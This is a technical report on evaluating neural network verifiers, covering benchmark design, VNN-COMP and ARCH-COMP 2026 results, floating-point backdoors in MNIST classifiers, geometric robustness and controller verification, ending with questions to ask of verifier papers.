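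This gives 80 × 5 × 3 = 1,200 instances. With a limit of 216 seconds per instance for every tool and group, a tool that timed out on all of them would run for 72 hours. Finding the 400 critical radii would take longer, about 47 CPU-days at the 2.8 CPU-hours per image that Bosman and colleagues needed for small MNIST classifiers. On networks as small as those of Troxell and colleagues, a mixed-integer solver can compute the radii exactly. Some searches will fail, and if they fail more often on untrained networks, the remaining untrained instances will be unusually easy, so the evaluator should report how many instances each group lost.

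The evaluator can make a fifth group without extra training by randomly shuffling the weights within each layer of the trained networks. This keeps the distribution of the weights but destroys what the network learned. If the shuffled networks are about as hard for a verifier as the trained ones, the sizes of the weights probably explain its results. If they are about as hard as networks with He weights, the learned arrangement matters more.

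Results for untrained and trained networks should stay separate, because a pooled total depends on how many networks of each kind the evaluator included. Suppose verifier A solves 90% of the untrained instances and 40% of the trained ones, while B solves 60% and 50%. With 300 untrained and 900 trained instances, each solves 630. With 600 of each, A solves 780 and B solves 660.

### What each outcome supports

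If one verifier leads on both untrained and trained networks, its advantage probably doesn't depend on training, at least for the architecture tested. In Wang and Tsiotras's comparison of splitting strategies, one strategy led on both, although the noise radius was ten times larger on MNIST than on the untrained fully connected networks. All the groups in a matched comparison share one architecture, so the next step is to repeat the comparison on a second.

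If a tool appears to lead only on random networks, that pattern needs a statistical check before anyone explains it. Suppose that, among the instances that only one of two tools solved, tool A beats tool B 20 to 8 on untrained networks (p = 0.04) and 16 to 10 on trained ones (p = 0.33). A's shares, 20 of 28 and 16 of 26, are similar, and a test of the difference between them gives a p-value of about 0.44, so the data are compatible with the same lead in both groups.

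If the difference is real, loose bounds are a likely cause. Interval bounds are extremely loose on wide random networks, so a tool with better initial bounds gains a lot on those networks but may gain little on networks with certified training. Comparing the tool's lead across the three trained groups can test this explanation. If the lead shrinks from standard to certified training, that would support the explanation, and the tool would still be a good choice for networks not trained for verification.

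A verifier may also outperform others only on trained networks. This may be because it benefits from stable neurons or sparse weights, which is a real advantage for anyone whose networks have them, or because its developers tuned it on MNIST classifiers. Testing on freshly trained copies rules out an advantage from settings chosen for particular network files, but not from settings chosen for MNIST in general, so the next check is to test it on a dataset the developers have not used.

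The ranking of verifiers can also change with network size, and solved counts may not show this. Suppose verifier A takes 0.1 seconds on a two-layer network and verifier B takes 5 seconds, but each further layer multiplies A's time by four and B's by two. At seven layers, A takes 102 seconds and B takes 160. At eight layers, A takes 410 and B takes 320. With a time limit of 216 seconds, both solve everything up to seven layers and nothing beyond, so their solved counts are the same at every size. Their running times show that B will be faster on larger networks if the trend continues. Running both on a few larger networks with a longer time limit would test this.

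The 2026 competition shows how much results can differ between generated and trained networks, although it was not a matched comparison. The table gives the number of unsat answers that Ladner and colleagues counted as correct.

| Tool | SAT ReLU (generated) | TLLVerifyBench (generated) | CIFAR100 (trained) | TinyImageNet (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 20 | 127 | 139 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 20 | 125 | 139 |
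| NeuralSAT | 50 | 20 | 104 | 100 |
| Bright | 50 | 19 | 89 | 104 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 20 | 88 | 75 |
| CORA | 50 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 8 | 93 | 80 |

CORA did almost as well as the leaders on the generated networks. It also entered both trained benchmarks but is missing from their results, which leave out tools that timed out on every instance. NNV did poorly on the generated networks but gave more unsat answers than PyRAT on both trained benchmarks.

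Training is only one possible reason for the difference in results. The SAT ReLU networks have at most 35,000 parameters and one hidden layer, while the CIFAR100 networks have at least 2.5 million parameters and 17 or more convolutional layers. Some of NNV's unsat answers may also not be proofs, because the tool includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The results are a good reason not to predict one column from another, but they can't show what training contributes.

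### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network normally uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every intermediate result, so the order of additions can change a sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both give 1.

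In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity used this effect to build backdoors. They started from an MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, trained to be robust at ε = 0.1, and added a neuron that sums constants such as those above. The neuron's output depends on the precision or the order of the calculation, and in the chosen environment it makes the network misclassify its inputs. Two of the five altered networks react to precision, and three, called Order1, Order2 and Order3, react to the order of additions.

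Each network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when its backdoor was inactive, but only 0.11% when it was active. The researchers ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. Order1's backdoor was active in five of them. On a GPU with the PyTorch library, changing the batch size from one to ten raised Order1's accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. Order2's backdoor was active in one environment and Order3's in none, although some orders of addition would trigger Order3's backdoor.

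Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. All ten configurations detected the backdoor in Order1, and four detected the one in Order2, which the researchers attributed to luck. None detected the backdoor in Order3 or a backdoor that reacts to a precision different from the verifier's own.

Two attacks published in 2021 preceded this work. Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the solver inside the verifier. On their network, three of the ten configurations above gave false proofs, including MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier. The attack failed against five others, probably because they rely on bound propagation instead of such a solver. The newer backdoors also work against verifiers that calculate correctly, because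 the deployed network's computation differs from the one verified.

The experiments show that a correct proof about real numbers can be worthless for a deployed network, but not how often this happens to a network that nobody has tampered with. The textbook bound on the rounding error from adding n terms in any order is about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. For an ordinary neuron with 784 inputs and terms whose absolute values sum to 10, the bound is about 0.0005. For Order3's neuron, which adds 512 ones to 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, it is about 1,026, which exceeds the difference between the exact sum, 512, and the output of 0 that triggers the backdoor.

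A verifier could in principle add such an allowance at every neuron, but the bounds would grow looser with each layer. Szász and colleagues point to two other remedies. If the deployed software always adds in the same order, interval bounds computed in that order, with the same precision and rounding, are sound for it. The second remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error. Another option is to verify the program that runs the network, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* does with networks written in C. All of these require the user to know the deployment environment in detail.

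### What a proof around one image covers

A local robustness proof covers one box around one image. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the box contains at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, of all possible inputs. Most possible inputs are meaningless noise, so this fraction overstates how little the proof covers. But a newly written digit will almost never fall inside an existing box, because a single pixel that differs by more than 0.1 puts it outside.

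The share of robust images still carries over as a statistical estimate. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in challenging_certified_training was provably robust on 66.04% of 10,000 test images, which gives a 95% interval of about 65% to 67% for the share of new photographs from the same source. The estimate is valid only if the evaluator hasn't filtered the images by difficulty, and it doesn't apply to photographs from a different camera or country.

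An operator could run the verifier on each new input while the system is in use. A proof would then show that small changes to that input don't affect the prediction, but the prediction could still be wrong. A verifier that needs several seconds per image would be too slow for most control tasks.

### Rotation, shear and camera motion

Real images rarely change by a small independent amount in each pixel. If an image shifts sideways by half a pixel, interpolation can change a black pixel next to a white one from 0 to 0.5, which is five times the usual MNIST radius of 0.1. Raising ε to 0.5 would not solve this, because the box around every image would then contain the same uniformly grey picture, and no classifier could be robust on images from two different classes.

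A verifier can instead describe the change itself. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, did this for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For a rotation, each pixel's value is a curved function of the angle. The simplest method records only each pixel's lowest and highest values, which loses the fact that all pixels depend on the same angle. Earlier work had replaced this interval with one straight line below the curve and one above it. Batten and colleagues used several lines on each side. They fitted the lines to sampled angles, computed how far the curve could cross them between samples, and shifted the lines by that amount so the bounds hold for every angle. Their implementation resolved up to 32% more cases than earlier approaches.

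Two VNN-COMP benchmarks also model realistic changes. The distribution-shift benchmark, from the developers of Marabou, joins an MNIST classifier to a second network that generates sheared versions of a digit. The verifier checks whether the classifier recognises every image generated from a small region of the generator's settings. In 2026, six tools solved all 72 instances, 64 unsat and 8 sat. The benchmark is now too easy to separate the leading tools, but it shows that they can handle this kind of property. However, its proofs don't cover real distortions that the generator never produces.

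MetaRoom tests classifiers of indoor objects against camera movement. It uses a dense three-dimensional map of points to compute what the camera would see as it moved along one axis or turned about another. The competition version records the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and gives the verifier the resulting box. This box contains every image the camera could see and many it could not, so an unsat answer is valid for the real movement, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces. Three tools solved 99 of the 100 instances, with 93 unsat and 6 sat answers, and the sat answers may overstate how fragile the classifiers are.

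The example movements that Ladner and colleagues give, 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees, are smaller than ordinary vibration would cause. Because the position varies along a single line, a user could cover a longer movement with many short intervals, but the verifier would have to succeed on all of them. Fifty intervals of ±0.01 mm, for example, span 1 mm.

Fog, rain and motion blur each need a separate formula or generator, and the evidence then depends on the accuracy of that formula or generator as well as on the proof.

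### Network size

Networks in VNN-COMP range from a few hundred to 138 million parameters. The last column shows the share of instances that α,β-CROWN solved in 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62% |
| CORA | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 84% |
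| CIFAR100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% |

A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 50 times as large as VGGNet-16 and 1,800 times as large as the bigger CIFAR100 network. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth of VGGNet-16's parameters and were the hardest networks for α,β-CROWN. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, so a perfect score on that benchmark doesn't mean that verifiers can handle ordinary noise on networks of that size. A paper that claims to verify a large network should state how many inputs can change, by how much, and how many neurons are unstable.

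SafeNLP avoids the size problem by verifying only part of the system. Its task is to recognise certain sentences, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of a sentence, converted them to numbers and drew the smallest box that contained the results. A proof covers every point in that box, but it doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, so it guarantees nothing about a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

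### A controller inside its loop

The same problem arises when a network controls a machine. The network reads the machine's state and issues a command, the machine moves, and the network reads the new state. In VNN-COMP, verifiers mostly check a single pass through a network, while a separate yearly exercise covers the whole loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 of these systems.

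A tool for this task encloses all the states the machine could be in after one control step, then uses that enclosure as the input for the next step, so any overestimate carries over into later steps. If each step made the enclosure 5% too wide, after 50 steps it would be more than 11 times as wide as it should be.

This limits the size of the networks. The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, yet some are still too hard to verify. A controller with three layers of 64 neurons keeps a simulated quadrotor at a target height for five seconds. CORA verified it in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the range of starting positions and speeds to a hundredth of its width. No tool verified a spacecraft-docking controller for the full range of starting states, although simulations suggested that it was safe.

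An aircraft example shows why verifying a property of the network alone may not be enough. VerticalCAS is a set of nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. In the test, the pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above the other and is already descending, and the two must stay at least 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked four rates of descent and two ways for the pilot to respond.

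At 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stayed far enough apart whether the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations or always chose the one that brought the aircraft closer. At 22.5, they stayed far enough apart only when the pilot chose the middle. At 25.5 and 28.5, both responses led to a violation. The networks were the same throughout, so at 22.5 feet per second safety depended on the pilot. The original requirement covers every sequence of choices a pilot could make, not just these two responses.

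The assumed timing of a controller can change the verification result. Three tools verified a pendulum controller under the assumption that it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a violation under that assumption.

Some findings from isolated networks do carry over. One benchmark includes two controllers that steer a robot past an obstacle. They have the same architecture, but one was trained in the standard way and the other with set-based training, a form of robust training. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. The benchmark has only one controller from each training method, but robust training made verification easier for all three tools, as it tends to for image classifiers.

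### The case for small control networks

The strongest argument for the practical value of verification comes from networks with few inputs. The benchmark for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, has 45 networks, each with five inputs, 300 hidden neurons and five possible turn advisories. Its ten properties concern flight situations instead of pixel noise. One covers every situation where the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which gives 186 instances.

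When researchers first verified these instances, the times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. This is progress on a task that resembles the intended use, and it does not depend on a choice of test images.

Testing alone would have missed some of the violations. SuperSimple's PGD attack found 38 of the 47 counterexamples, and SobolBox found 42. More tests would help, but even a million random tests without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with failures on up to about three in a million inputs, and an aircraft could encounter one of those inputs. A proof rules out failures on every input in its stated set, as long as the verifier is sound and the deployed arithmetic matches what was verified.

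Other benchmarks come closer to a complete system by including a model of the controlled machine in the network file. Cersyve combines a controller, the equations of motion and a safety certificate, and its properties cover every state within the stated limits instead of a small region around one example. Three tools solved all 12 of its instances. LSNC-ReLU, which has only 275 parameters, does something similar for the stability of a small drone. However, it replaces the drone's physics with a small network that approximates it, so a proof applies to the real drone only as far as the approximation holds.

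Closed-loop tools also benefit directly from work on isolated networks. CROWN-Reach analyses controllers with the bound-propagation library behind α,β-CROWN, so better bounds on ordinary benchmarks can improve its results. A good VNN-COMP result is strong evidence that a tool will be useful for a control network with a few inputs and a clearly stated property, but much weaker evidence for a large image classifier in an uncontrolled environment.

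### Questions to ask of a verifier paper

- How many different networks did the researchers use, and how did they train or generate them? A thousand instances on one network are still evidence about one network.
- Do they report random, constructed and trained networks separately?
- How did they choose the noise radius, and did they filter the images? The paper should give the numbers of sat and unsat answers.
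- How many of the instances can a plain attack or simple linear bounds solve?
- Would the ranking change with another time limit, or with each tool's default settings?
- Has the verifier faced instances with well-hidden counterexamples?
- Does the proof cover the arithmetic of the deployed network, including its precision and order of operations?
- Does the input set contain the changes that will occur in use?
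- Which parts of the system lie outside the network file, and what does the proof assume about them?
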